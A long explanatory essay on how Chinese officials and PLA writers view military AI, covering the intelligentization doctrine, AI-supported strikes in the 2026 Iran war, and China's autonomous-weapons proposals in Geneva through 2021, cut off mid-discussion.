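# Chinese views of AI in warfare, AI-supported strikes, and US–China talks on military AI

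## Who speaks for China on military AI, and what the main terms mean

Military artificial intelligence is software that helps armed forces detect targets, sort intelligence, plan operations or guide weapons. China and the United States are both building it into their forces and have begun to discuss limits on it. China's position is hard to interpret because its officials publicly warn against letting algorithms decide who lives and who dies, while its military press calls AI decisive for future war and tells officers to adopt it faster. American and Israeli strikes that used AI, especially in the 2026 war with Iran, made both messages more forceful.

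China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), answer to the Communist Party through its Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs. RAND (2026), an American research institute, describes AI as central to "intelligentization", Xi's drive for forces in which AI shapes sensing, command and weapons. Many people in China write and talk about that drive, and foreign headlines tend to attribute all their views to "China". A speech by Xi and an essay by a staff officer are very different evidence, and mixing them up creates some of the apparent contradiction in Chinese views.

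### Ranking the voices

Alice Miller, a former CIA analyst of Chinese politics, ranks a Chinese statement by its issuer's place in the institutional hierarchy. The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017) is a guide to her scheme, which she set out for the China scholar Michael Swaine. Leaders' speeches and the official statements of ministry spokespeople stand at the top. An editorial in People's Daily ranks high because the newspaper represents the Party's Central Committee. An article by one scholar or Party member ranks lower, because no committee produced or approved it. For military AI, her reasoning gives roughly this order:

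| Voice | Main audience | Weight as evidence of policy |
|---|---|---|
| Xi's speeches, Party plans | Party, state and military officials | Highest |
| Defence and foreign ministry spokespeople | Foreign governments and press, the Chinese public | High, for the position China will defend in public |
| Xinhua, the state news agency | Other media, which reprint it | High when it transmits an official text |
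| PLA Daily editorials in the paper's own name | Officers and soldiers | High |
| Signed PLA Daily commentaries | Officers and soldiers | Low singly, more in bulk |
| Military academics in journals | Other Chinese defence experts | Low for policy, good for debates |
| Global Times | Mass-market readers, foreign press | Low |
| Think-tank and television commentators | Often foreign audiences | Lowest |

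On 30 July 2026 the Politburo, the Party's leading body, held a study session on military modernization. CSIS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes in its introduction to an earlier session that these meetings can signal which issues the senior leadership considers important. According to Xinhua's Chinese report, *习近平在中共中央政治局第二十七次集体学习时强调* (2026), Xi called for wider military use of "unmanned intelligent technology" and for the gradual building of an "intelligentized military system". Few Chinese statements on military AI carry more authority, but this was one sentence in a long text about Party control, corruption and combat readiness. Xinhua's first English bulletin, *Xi stresses political guidance, innovation in military modernization* (2026), had only two sentences and did not mention AI, though a longer English version followed half an hour later. Reuters' *China's Xi urges deeper anti-graft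 fight in military, Xinhua reports* (2026) led with corruption.

The ministries address foreign audiences more than the Party does. *Analysis of the PRC's MND Websites* (Exovera, 2025) found much less information on the defence ministry's English site than on its Chinese one. The ministry says its website exists partly to present the military as a "mighty, civilized and peaceful force". An official warning about killer algorithms serves that image, but Chinese diplomats then have to defend the warning as China's position, which they don't have to do for a newspaper essay.

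A statement's authority depends more on who makes it than on which outlet publishes it. In March 2026 Global Times, a commercial subsidiary of People's Daily that Miller considers non-authoritative, published a report by Guo Yuandan (2026), *国防支出首提“智能化”,专家解读*, on that year's defence spending. It quoted Zhang Xiaogang, the spokesman for the military delegation at the national legislature, who for the first time listed "intelligentized" alongside "mechanized" and "informatized" as a focus of the budget. The wording followed a Party plan of October 2025. The report also quoted Zhang Junshe, a military commentator, who judged that the PLA's intelligentization had only just begun. The plan and the spokesman's statement are official, while Zhang Junshe's judgement is one expert's opinion.

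PLA Daily is the official newspaper of the Central Military Commission, and its main readers are soldiers. Military rules require subscriptions down to squad level, according to State Media Monitor's *People's Liberation Army Daily* (2026). The paper published more than 2,600 editorials, commentaries and theory articles in 2025, about seven a day, which is too many for each to set policy. Much of this output explains a leader's phrase to the ranks or scolds them for being slow to act on it. Zhang Long's *The "Cans" and "Cannots" of the Military Application of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is an example of the first kind, from the navy's newspaper. It appeared in a series meant to teach sailors what Xi's call for "unmanned intelligent combat forces" implied. Zhang Xicheng's *在智能化赛道上奋勇争先* (2026) is an example of the second. He told PLA Daily's readers in November that preparing for intelligentized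 war is an exam question that nobody may skip, and complained that some units have received new equipment but still plan by old habits. His essay could be read as a policy statement announcing an AI-driven army, but if it is read as a complaint to colleagues, it suggests that adoption is lagging.

Any signed commentary calls for caution. RAND's *Deciphering PLA Media Commentaries on North Korea*, which covers a different subject from military AI, concluded that isolated articles often lack authority and that their writers had little effect on policy. Shifts across many articles over several years could still reflect changes in official thinking.

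Military academics write mostly for each other. For *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, Bresnick (2024) read 130 Chinese journal articles and concentrated on the 59 that discuss obstacles to military AI. He thinks the writers had little reason to mislead, since they were addressing Chinese colleagues, but he warns that self-censorship may have shaped the articles and makes no claim about their influence. Even a senior officer's article can be a recommendation to the PLA rather than an order. For example, Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, who heads a PLA engineering university, argued in the journal China Military Science that algorithms should develop optimal plans and AI should automate decisions in real time, according to InternetUA's *Китайські військові теоретики окреслили роль ШІ у війнах майбутнього* (2026), a summary of a Bloomberg report.

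Commentators such as Victor Gao, vice-president of a Beijing think tank, are at the bottom of the table. Gao told a conference in Malaysia that China would "never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance". The headline on ChinaTechNews.com's *AI becomes the new arms race* (2026) presented this as a warning from China to the United States, but Gao was not speaking for a ministry. Commentators like him, and Global Times, still have some use. The political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss told The China Project that non-authoritative pieces show the limits of acceptable debate and the domestic pressure that the government chooses to allow.

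Books and reference works compiled by committees deserve more weight than any essay. Peter Mattis, in *Observations on PLA Studies* (2015), passes on the rule of thumb that authoritative PLA books have editorial committees and have gone through several departments. One such book is *Science of Military Strategy* (2020), a textbook from the PLA's National Defense University that senior officers study. Another is the PLA's official dictionary of military terms. A new edition, the first since 2011, reached the forces in November 2026. Kang Zizhan and Jia Qilong (2026), in *新版《军语》新词新义折射备战打仗鲜明导向*, report that its compilers updated more than 80 per cent of the content and added terms such as "unmanned swarm saturation attack". But the expert they quote says the dictionary suits joint operations under "informatized" conditions, the older stage of networks and precision weapons. The newer term "intelligentized",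 which commentators already use, does not appear in their report.

### "Military struggle"

The term "military struggle" (军事斗争) in these texts regularly alarms foreign readers. In Party language, it covers all uses of armed force for political ends, from deterrence and peacetime confrontation to open war. "Preparations for military struggle" is roughly what other armies call force planning and readiness. The phrase has been part of Chinese strategy for decades, and its appearance in a speech does not mean that war is near.

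The kind of war the PLA must prepare for changes over time. In *China's New Military Strategy*, an analysis for the Jamestown Foundation, Fravel (2015) explains that the Central Military Commission sets it in a "military strategic guideline", which governs all the PLA's combat-related activities. After the 1991 Gulf War showed what precision weapons could do, the then leader Jiang Zemin placed the "basis of preparations for military struggle" on local wars under "high-technology conditions". The Commission revised the formula in 2004 and again by 2015, when it became winning "informationized local wars". The Commission thus uses changes in technology to judge what form war will take, and that judgment guides what the PLA buys and trains for.

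AI enters at the start of that reasoning. In October 2026 PLA Daily's *把握军事智能化发展时与势* (2026) opened with a remark by Friedrich Engels that technical advances, once armies use them, force changes in the way of fighting, often against the commanders' will. A month later *智能化技术赋能军事理论转化运用* (2026), on the newspaper's theory page, described intelligent technology as reshaping how war works and how forces organize for it. The connection is looser in Xi's July 2026 text, which is at the top of the ranking. Xi credits the army with managing to "struggle", prepare for war and build itself up all at once, and in a separate passage he orders it to change with AI. He leaves the theory of how AI changes military struggle to others, and when Bresnick wrote in 2024, the PLA had issued no official guidance on its concepts for intelligentized warfare.

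### One kill chain, step by step

A kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. For example, a force might use a kill chain to destroy a mobile missile launcher that moves between warehouses near a port.

The first step is detection, in which a drone films the port and image-recognition software flags a vehicle with the outline of a launcher. Such software is attractive because it can process large amounts of video. Ukraine's deputy defence minister said in 2025 that AI analyses more than 50,000 video streams from the front each month, according to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026). Data fusion then combines the video with other evidence, such as a radio signal and a satellite image of fresh tracks, to revise the estimated probability that the vehicle is a launcher. Zhang Guangshan and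 Meng Guangteng (2026), in *理解把握智能化战争认知方式变革*, a PLA Daily commentary, describe algorithms that correlate such data in seconds or even milliseconds and give the commander intelligence already cleaned and ranked by priority.

At target nomination, software adds the launcher to a list of proposed targets and ranks it against the others. Weapon matching then determines which aircraft, missile or drone can reach the port in time, with what warhead, and what other task would have to wait. Zhang Xicheng is referring to this step when he writes of algorithms being deeply involved in the "allocation of fire". An officer then approves the strike and a crew launches it. For damage assessment, software compares images from before and after the strike, and if the launcher has survived, it goes back on the list.

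Errors also pass down the chain. If the recognition software mistakes a fuel truck for a launcher, the officer at the end may see only a high-scoring entry on a list. Chatham House names two ordinary causes of such errors: faulty training data and field conditions that differ from those in training.

### Decision support, autonomous weapons and human control

All the software in the invented case belongs to AI decision-support systems, which sort intelligence, propose targets or draft plans for people to approve or reject. If the drone carried a warhead and dived at whatever its own software classified as a launcher, it would be an autonomous weapon, even if its recognition software were identical, because once someone activated it, it would select and attack targets without further human action. The Hudson Institute, an American think tank, finds that the PLA is pursuing both autonomous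 drone swarms and decision support that uses machine learning for sensor data and faster command decisions.

Three phrases describe a person's role in a weapon system's attacks. With a human *in* the loop, the system cannot attack until somebody approves. With a human *on* the loop, it attacks without approval, but somebody watches and can stop it. With a human *out of* the loop, nobody can intervene after the system is activated. A single force may use all three on the same day. For instance, a person may approve each strike on a building while a ship's defences shoot down incoming missiles under supervision.

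The phrases are crude because they describe whether a person has a say, but not how much influence that person has. An officer who must clear 200 proposed targets in an hour, with 18 seconds for each, counts as "in the loop", and so does one who spends a day on a single target. Decision-support systems also shape the decision before anyone makes it. For example, the officer may never see a launcher that the software ranked fortieth. Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (2026) calls such systems "epistemic actors" because, according to the passages quoted in Small Wars Journal (2026), they determine "which data are viable and valuable" and then present commanders with "actionable options".

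The Chinese military writers Zhang and Meng describe their division of labour as "human brain qualitative, machine quantitative", meaning that people keep strategic judgement and the weighing of values, and machines do the rest. They also want drones, scouts and front-line soldiers to assess threats without waiting for instructions, so that the force can keep functioning after an enemy has knocked out its headquarters. This covers assessing threats, not permission to fire, but a drone that has lost contact with headquarters is also unsupervised. *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (Lim 2026) notes that PLA Daily has promised for years that AI will not take the commander's place, though an army could technically keep that promise with the eighteen-second officer.

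### Why "AI-directed strike" is a disputed label

Calling a strike "AI-directed" implies both that software chose the target and that the people involved did little more than carry out its choice. Militaries reject the second claim. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the American campaign against Iran, confirmed that his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools". He said the tools cut some processes from hours or days to seconds, but that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". The Israeli military has called its systems "merely tools for analysts in the target identification process". Both have an obvious interest in saying so, and neither statement shows how long people spent reviewing a given target or how often they rejected one.

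Critics have the opposite difficulty, since they can rarely show that AI was used in a particular strike. On 28 February 2026 a strike hit a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed at least 168 people by Iran's count. When Chatham House wrote about it a month later, nobody had confirmed whether AI played any part in planning or carrying it out. It was also unclear how far American forces were relying on the Maven Smart System, the US military's AI-enabled platform for managing targets. "AI-supported strike" is the more defensible term because it means only that AI helped to find or rank the target or plan the strike, though using it still requires evidence in each case.

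## 2017 to 2025: how AI entered Chinese military doctrine

Chinese doctrine divides the PLA's modernization into three overlapping stages: mechanization, informatization and intelligentization. Mechanization gives an army engines, armour and aircraft, and the PLA had not finished it when Xi called for intelligentization in 2017.

### From one clause in a speech to a national plan

China's 2015 defence white paper used "intelligent" as one of several words for the new weapons that armies were developing, alongside "stealthy" and "unmanned", according to the Jamestown Foundation's *The Chinese Military Reforms and Transforms in the "New Era"*. Xi gave the word a broader meaning in October 2017 at the 19th Party Congress, the five-yearly meeting where the Party's leader sets out its programme. The official English translation has him telling the armed forces to "speed up development of intelligent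 military", though specialists usually translate the phrase as speeding up "military intelligentization". It was one clause in a sentence that also covered training and joint operations. Xi set deadlines of 2020 for basic mechanization, 2035 for modernizing the armed forces and mid-century for making them "world-class", but none for intelligentization.

Some officers saw much more in the clause. Within days Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, whom Bresnick quotes, called intelligentization a "rare opportunity" to overtake competitors "on the curve". The phrase comes from motor racing, where a driver who can't pass on the straight may pass at a bend. The PLA was decades behind the United States in the weapons of the previous stage, and Liu hoped a change of technology would make some of that lead worth less.

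In July 2019, China's State Council Information Office published a white paper, *China's National Defense in the New Era*, which announced that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". A paragraph later, the paper conceded that the PLA has "yet to complete the task of mechanization", urgently needs better informatization and "still lags far behind the world's leading militaries". It also listed "technology surprise" among the risks to China's military security. The paper can be read both as an announcement of ambition and as an admission of worry about being left behind, but foreign commentary tends to pick up only the ambition.

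Under the five-year plan for 2021–25, the PLA was to develop all three stages together rather than finish one before starting the next. By the 20th Party Congress in October 2022, Xi was speaking of intelligent warfare as something to prepare for now. In the military section of his report, reproduced in China Daily's *Party maps out path to progress* (2022), he told the PLA to study the characteristics of "informatized and intelligent warfare" and the laws that govern it. This instruction to work out a doctrine suggests that the PLA did not yet have one. Xi also called for faster development of "unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities". Zhao and Su's *Dominating the Battlefield* (2024), on the advantages of unmanned forces, is part of the navy newspaper's series on that phrase.

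The Party's October 2025 recommendations for the next five-year plan went further than the 2022 report. The Party called for unmanned, intelligent forces "and our capabilities to counter them", where the 2022 report had mentioned only the forces. It also linked an "intelligent military system" to better use of data, after Chinese specialists had complained for years about poor use of data. The national legislature adopted the full plan for 2026–30 in March 2026. Nishanth P (2026), in *China's new five-year plan reinforces PLA shift to 'intelligentised' warfare*, reads the plan as giving priority to AI, autonomous systems and the networks that connect them.

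### What the theorists expect AI to do

A 2019 article in PLA Daily proposed a test for when one form of war has replaced another. Its author divided history into wars fought with blades, firearms, machines and information. A new form arrives when three things have changed in turn: the technology of the main weapons, the organization of the forces and the way they fight. The change in weapons is decisive, and the other two follow from it. By this test, an army that buys drones but keeps its old organization and way of fighting has not entered a new form of war. The author concluded that recent wars mixed several generations of warfare and were moving towards an advanced stage of informatized war, with intelligentized features becoming more obvious.

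Official texts are vague about what that stage involves, so most of what outsiders know comes from reading many writings by Chinese officers and scholars. *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (Pollpeter and Kerrigan 2021), a study for the American research organization CNA, analysed 52 articles that Chinese outlets published between Xi's 2017 speech and December 2020, three-quarters of them from military publications. Most of the writers never defined intelligent warfare, but they broadly agreed that its ingredients were data, algorithms and computing power. Some expected war to become a contest between the two sides' algorithms.

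Their main reason is speed. Military theorists describe combat as a loop in which each side observes, interprets what it sees, decides and acts, and the Chinese writers expect AI to shorten every step. Speed matters because targets can move after they are sighted. A warship at 30 knots, for example, can travel 20 nautical miles in 40 minutes, but only five in ten minutes. If a staff takes 40 minutes to get from a sighting to a missile launch, the ship could be anywhere in a circle with sixteen times the area it would have if the staff took ten. The faster staff needs fewer sensors and missiles, and its opponent is always reacting to a situation that has already changed.

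Li Minghai, of the PLA's National Defense University, made an extreme version of the argument about speed. The Washington Times (2019) reported that he called AI a key "war-winning mechanism" in PLA Daily that January. CENJOWS (2019), an Indian military research centre, quotes him as writing that the side with better algorithms could "quickly and accurately predict the situation on the battlefield" and so achieve "winning before the war". He expected quantum computing to supply some of the processing power.

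Faster decisions help little if a sensor can't send what it finds to a weapon within range of the target. Chinese strategists therefore write about war as a clash between whole systems of sensors, networks, headquarters and weapons, in which the side whose system holds together wins. AI is supposed to connect these parts by combining their data and sending the result to whoever can use it. One scholar in Bresnick's sample wrote the expected gain as "1+1>2". The idea was still current in January 2026, when People's Daily republished an article from the military newspaper that treated data, algorithms and networks as decisive factors in combat and called for faster, more adaptable command, according to Chinascope's *Theoretical, Strategic, and Operational Foundations of Intelligentized Warfare*.

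Swarms depend on the same links, which let drones coordinate among themselves. An air force can't train a pilot for each of several hundred cheap drones, but a few people can direct a group that coordinates itself. Losing individual drones then matters less, and the defender may use an expensive missile on each one. Some writers in Pollpeter and Kerrigan's sample thought that low-cost robots would let weaker countries "even the odds" against stronger ones. This is a large part of the appeal for the PLA, which measures itself against the American military.

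Foreign readers are least familiar with the step from attacking machines to attacking minds. If command depends on data and algorithms, an attacker can corrupt them to give the enemy commander a false picture, or act so fast that the commander loses confidence in any picture. Some Chinese writers connect this to Sun Tzu's ideal of winning without fighting. Pollpeter and Kerrigan found wide agreement among the Chinese writers they studied that the cognitive side of war would matter more, but only some of those writers made winning without fighting the aim. Pollpeter and Kerrigan also concluded that the PLA had no settled view of what intelligent warfare fundamentally is. A paper published by Japan's Ministry of Defense therefore probably goes too far when it describes direct control of the enemy's will as the core concept of intelligentized warfare and finds Chinese thinkers clear on this.

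The writers also disagreed about the role of humans. Most wanted humans to keep command, especially of strategy, while giving machines more autonomy at the tactical level. A minority expected machines to eventually replace people completely, because combat would become too fast and complex for anyone to follow. The majority's position is more comfortable politically, but the minority's follows more directly from the argument about speed, because if minutes decide battles, every pause for human approval is a disadvantage.

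### The argument applied to air war

Chinese theorists think the air offers the most scope for autonomy, according to *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead*, a 2021 analysis by CSBA, a Washington think tank. Autonomy is technically easier there because the sky has fewer obstacles and radio works unless someone jams it. The journal articles that Bresnick read describe how broken, changing terrain makes sensors less reliable on the ground and how water cuts off long-range communication with undersea drones.

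The theorists imagine two kinds of air operation. In the first, a crewed fighter acts as a "mothership" and its pilot directs autonomous drones. In the second, a mass of intelligent drones overwhelms the enemy with sheer numbers. If the two were combined, drones flying ahead of the fighter would find the enemy's radars and pass their positions back, and a swarm would then fill the enemy's screens with more tracks than the defenders could sort in time. The attackers would have moved on to their next decision before the opposing commander worked out which drones mattered. The theorists call this a "cognitive confrontation", and CSBA reports that they value the psychological effect even more than destroying aircraft.

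All of this depends on radio links. A remotely controlled drone exchanges data with one operator, but the drones in a swarm have to keep sharing data with each other, which takes a much more complex network. Chinese specialists complained that jamming could cut a drone off from its ground station and that satellite links were slow. Some wanted better networks, while others wanted to give the drones more autonomy so that losing the link would matter less. More autonomy is cheaper and may work better, but it makes a human commander's control depend partly on how much the enemy jams. A promise that a person will approve every attack is hardest to keep when links are jammed, as the theorists expect them to be in battle.

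### What Chinese specialists doubted

Bresnick's 2024 study for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is still the fullest account in English of these doubts, though it is partly out of date because its sources are from 2020 to 2022. Of the 59 articles he studied closely, 20 came from people at the PLA or its academies, 16 from engineers and researchers in the defence industry and 12 from academics at civilian universities. The rest came from elsewhere or named no affiliation. He recorded the problems and proposed remedies in each article. Because open criticism of the PLA can damage a career, he counted a recommendation to improve something as a sign that the writer thought it deficient. This is reasonable, but he may have counted some routine calls for more research as admissions of weakness.

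The data problem was the most specific to China. Experts from the Dalian Naval Academy wrote that the military still recorded some of its data on paper and seldom digitized it, which introduced errors and kept other units from training their own systems on it. China had also not fought a war for more than four decades. Its exercises produce data but lack the scale and intensity of combat, so a model trained on that data may behave differently in a real battle. Even combat data would be hard to label because the enemy tries to deceive, and if analysts mislabel decoys as tanks, the model learns to find decoys.

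As remedies, the writers proposed simulated data, methods that learn from small samples, and transfer learning, in which engineers adapt a model trained on one problem to a similar one. Others suggested paying commercial firms for help. Simulation can produce combat data during a long peace, but some of the same experts pointed out that it is slow and expensive, and that simulated battles are only as realistic as their designers' guesses.

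Many of the specialists did not trust the models either. They worried that officers would reject advice whose reasoning they could not trace, or follow it too readily. They thought that AI could not make value judgements or reliably tell fighters from civilians, and that small manipulations of an image could fool it. Testing offered limited reassurance, because nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might face. Standards were also weak. One article described combat systems developing in "scattered and chaotic conditions". Researchers at Tsinghua University wrote that military AI in China was "still in its infancy" compared with other powers. Bresnick thinks they overstated the gap, but most of the experts he read believed that the United States was ahead.

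The sharpest disagreement with Li's vision came from Hu Jianwen and Wang Keqiang, who argued in the military newspaper PLA Daily (2020) that computer wargames are poorly suited to predicting results. Better data and models can correct some errors, they wrote, but war involves so much chance that the same battle could end in many different ways, and neither one simulation nor the average of many will necessarily come close to what happens. If they are right, no amount of computing power will make "winning before the war" possible. They wanted machines to calculate movement and fuel, and people to make command decisions and judge damage.

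Hu and Wang added that the most famous successes of wargaming, including the Japanese rehearsals for Pearl Harbor and Midway, came before computers. Midway is an awkward example because it suggests that people can override a model even when it is right. By a well-known Japanese account, the admiral in charge of that rehearsal overruled a finding that American bombers had sunk two of his carriers, and the real battle went much worse for Japan.

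Commanders' habits were a further obstacle. Hu and Wang wanted staff officers to use planning software as readily as a calculator or scratch paper, which implies that many didn't. For years the PLA has criticized some of its officers for the "five incapables": they cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or handle surprises. Pollpeter and Kerrigan found no article that recommended AI as a remedy for these failings, though decision-support software might seem designed for such officers. The idea may have been too embarrassing to propose. Officers who cannot judge a situation would also have trouble noticing when the software has misjudged it.

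Party control makes the problem harder. The Party can indoctrinate officers, promote the loyal ones and punish the rest, but it has no comparable control over an algorithm. Many of the writers in Pollpeter and Kerrigan's sample cited the Marxist and Maoist teaching that people decide wars, and argued that machines lack human creativity and flexibility. The two researchers suggest that wide use of AI could weaken the advantage that the PLA has always claimed from its soldiers' political commitment. Leaders also have not relaxed their own authority to make room for faster systems. The October 2025 recommendations reaffirmed the Party's "absolute leadership" of the armed forces and the final responsibility of the Central Military Commission's chairman before discussing unmanned forces. Because important decisions go up to Xi, the PLA will find it hard to use all the speed that the theorists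 promise.

### Speed as a danger

Xu Zhidong and Yang Lei argued in the same issue of PLA Daily that AI could make war more likely. If AI lets one side find targets and plan strikes within moments, the other side has less time to respond, which gives each a stronger reason to strike first in a crisis. A machine's misjudgement could also have devastating results. Cheap unmanned forces may make a government readier to go to war because it expects few casualties. And when an underwater drone or software can both scout and attack, the other side may mistake scouting for an attack.

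Xu and Yang did not expect this to stop anyone, because they wrote that no major power will risk falling behind a rival. They described AI competition as a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would be safer if both held back, but neither dares to do so alone. Their reasoning explains how Chinese writers can warn about military AI and call for more of it without hypocrisy. It also gives China a reason to want limits that bind the United States equally and to distrust any limit it cannot verify.

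Some of their colleagues saw an opportunity in the same mechanism. Pollpeter and Kerrigan found writers who expected AI to favour the side that moves first, and inferred that the PLA might seek that advantage over the United States. Most of the scholars whom Bresnick cites worried instead about pre-emptive strikes, arms races and loss of control over escalation. His sample exaggerates how common this worry is, because six of the seven keyword pairs in his search combined AI or machine learning with deterrence, nuclear weapons or strategic stability. The study is good evidence that Chinese journals print such concerns, but poor evidence of how many officers share them.

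### What has changed since the study

The newest articles Bresnick reviewed appeared in December 2022, a few weeks after the release of ChatGPT. They described AI as suited only to narrow tasks with clear boundaries and unable to handle abstract concepts. Current models reason through abstract problems and carry out long tasks with little help, so using one to summarize reports or draft plans no longer looks speculative.

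The concern about data is less dated. Better models can learn more from small samples, but they cannot supply records of a war that China has not fought, and they can still misidentify a target that an enemy has disguised. The October 2025 call to exploit data resources suggests that the leadership also considers the problem unsolved. Access to hardware has become a bigger obstacle since most of the articles were published. Nearly all of them came out before October 2022, when Washington restricted exports of advanced chips to China, and only a few discussed the need to make such chips at home.

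Human habits seem to have changed least. In 2026, Zhang Xicheng complained in PLA Daily about units that plan by old habits, much the same point that Hu and Wang made in their 2020 essay. Two essays are thin evidence about an army of about two million people, but they fit the test from 2019, in which new weapons come first and the organization and methods have to catch up.

### Ukraine, and Gaza, before the war with Iran

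Chinese officers have long studied other countries' wars to make up for their own lack of combat experience, and before 2022 some of them admired Russia's. In a May 2020 PLA Daily article, Liu Weiqi praised the Russian intervention in Syria as a well-designed campaign. Liu credited the Russian general staff with matching its political aims to new technology, including a "combat robot company" that fought alongside crewed units, and with achieving surprise and efficiency.

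Less than two years later, Russia invaded Ukraine and did far worse than almost anyone expected. Aita's *Future Air Battles Envisioned by China*, a chapter from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies on the PLA's lessons from the war, starts with Russia's failure to win control of the sky in the opening air battle, which was usually thought to largely decide the course of a modern war. The war became one of attrition. This is an uncomfortable precedent for a theory of quick victory through better information. An army that plans to win by deciding faster still needs enough drones and missiles for a long war if its opening attack fails.

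In 2022 Xi asked for a larger "proportion" of new kinds of forces. The 2025 recommendations asked for greater "scale", for forces that meet "actual combat needs" and for defences against other countries' unmanned systems. The war in Ukraine, in which both sides used enormous numbers of drones, is a likely influence, though the drafters did not name it. In March 2026 a writer in the military newspaper argued for victory through quantity, with swarms of cheap, mass-produced drones in place of a few expensive systems. The article appeared less than three weeks after the war with Iran began, so that war may also have inspired it. *Achieving Victory Through Quantity*, from the US Army War College's Strategic Studies Institute, presents the article as part of a debate among PLA theorists about what to buy.

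The war in Ukraine is also relevant to the complaint about data. Ukrainian forces were using AI to analyse video from the front, and each day of fighting gave them new examples of real vehicles under camouflage. The PLA had data from exercises and simulations, and Chinese engineers would find the Ukrainian footage harder to copy than a Ukrainian drone.

Chinese military writers raised ethical objections to AI in warfare well before Israel's use of AI to propose targets became a public controversy in late 2023. In articles from 2017 to 2020, Pollpeter and Kerrigan found warnings that AI might fail to distinguish civilians from soldiers and that people who fight through screens become numb to killing. Other writers asked who should be held accountable when designers, manufacturers and operators all contribute to an attack. The war in Gaza raised the same question of responsibility and may have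 strengthened these objections, which also predate China's later quarrel with the United States over Iran.

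## 2018 to early 2026: China's position on autonomous weapons and the first talks with the United States

While PLA theorists wrote about fighting with AI, Chinese diplomats in Geneva were discussing limits on it under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Each of the treaty's protocols restricts one kind of weapon, such as incendiaries or blinding lasers. The treaty's members began meeting about lethal autonomous weapons in 2014. They decide by consensus, so any one government can block a new protocol.

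On 13 April 2018, the last day of a week of talks, China told the meeting for the first time that it wanted to negotiate a protocol against fully autonomous lethal weapons. France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States all rejected new law at the same session, according to Wareham's *Report on Activities* (2018). The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018), the coalition of activist groups that Wareham coordinated, asked the Chinese delegates what they meant, and they replied that they wanted to ban the use of such weapons but not their development or production. The campaign still welcomed China that day as one of 26 countries calling for a ban, but it put an asterisk beside China's name in its May 2018 list.

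### A ban on use only

A ban of this kind would let an army design, test and stockpile autonomous weapons, but not use them in war. Other countries would struggle to check compliance in advance, because a drone that waits for a person's approval and a drone that doesn't may differ only in their software.

The idea had a precedent. In a December 2016 paper, China had supported a binding protocol modeled on the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which forbids countries to use such lasers or transfer them to others but does not restrict development or production. But armies want autonomous weapons much more than they ever wanted blinding lasers.

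China's signals in April 2018 were also inconsistent. Kania (2018) pointed out in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* that China's position paper, released a few days before the announcement, had dropped the country's 2016 support for a protocol. On the day of the announcement, the Chinese air force published details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms, though a ban on use would have permitted such a contest.

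### The definition, criterion by criterion

In the 2018 position paper, China named five characteristics of a lethal autonomous weapon. It repeated them almost word for word in its *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), which proposed a ban on weapons that have "all of the five". A weapon that lacked any one of them would therefore fall outside the ban.

The first is lethality, meaning a sufficient lethal payload. This excludes scout drones, jammers and all software that finds targets for other weapons. AI decision-support systems therefore fall outside the definition, however strongly they influence the officer who approves the strike.

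The second, autonomy, means that humans neither intervene nor exercise control during "the entire process of executing a task". A drone that searches and aims by itself but waits for permission to attack does not qualify. A drone that a person steers to the battlefield and then releases may not qualify either, because a person controlled part of the process. The Pentagon's definition would cover the second drone, because it depends only on what a weapon can do once activated.

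The third criterion is that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started. Almost any drone falls outside the category if engineers give it an abort command. China did not explain whether this is still true when the enemy is jamming the link that carries the command, the situation in which some Chinese specialists wanted drones to have more autonomy.

Fourth, the weapon must kill and maim "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets". The laws of war already forbid indiscriminate attacks, so a ban limited to such weapons would add little. It wouldn't cover even Israel's Harpy, which China bought in the 1990s. The Harpy is a drone that circles until it detects a radar, then dives into it without human approval. Because it attacks only radars, it isn't indiscriminate in China's sense.

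The last criterion, "evolution", requires the weapon to learn from its surroundings and expand its abilities beyond what people expected. Engineers usually finish training recognition software before deployment, so most weapons that use it would not meet this criterion. Neither would an ordinary landmine, although it arguably meets the other four: it is lethal, it operates without human control once laid, it can't be switched off, and it can't distinguish soldiers from civilians.

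China's five criteria draw on concerns that delegates discussed at the April 2018 meeting. The chair's summary, published by the United Nations, records discussion of lethality, a "stop button" and machines that might redefine their own targets by learning. Each criterion is a reasonable concern, but a ban that applied only to weapons meeting all five would cover almost nothing. Militaries would probably not want such a weapon anyway, since they generally want to be able to stop the weapons they use.

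The PLA's own dictionary had a much broader definition. The 2011 edition, which Kania quotes, defines an AI weapon as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically. Such a weapon may have an off switch, and it is supposed to tell targets apart. The PLA could therefore describe the weapons it was interested in quite well, but the diplomats proposed banning a different kind.

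Kania suspected that China might be trying to pressure the United States and other democracies, whose publics care more about the issue, while keeping its own options open. She also thought the PLA unlikely to use weapons it could not control, because its command culture values central control and distrusts even human subordinates who act on their own. Both explanations could be true. China may sincerely dislike the weapons it offered to ban, in which case it would give up little by banning them.

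The US paper *Characteristics of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2017) proposed that the group identify characteristics of these weapons instead of negotiating a definition. The United States opposed a new treaty and relied on existing law and on a Pentagon directive that requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It defined the weapons broadly but did not propose a ban, while China proposed a ban with a very narrow definition, so neither position would have prohibited most of the weapons that either country was likely to build.

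### Human control without a ban, 2021 to 2025

In December 2021 China widened its focus from autonomous weapons to military AI as a whole. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021) asked countries, "especially major countries", not to use AI to seek "absolute military advantage", start wars or pursue hegemony. It called for weapons to remain under human control, for people to bear final responsibility, and for "efforts" to ensure that people can suspend a weapon at any time.

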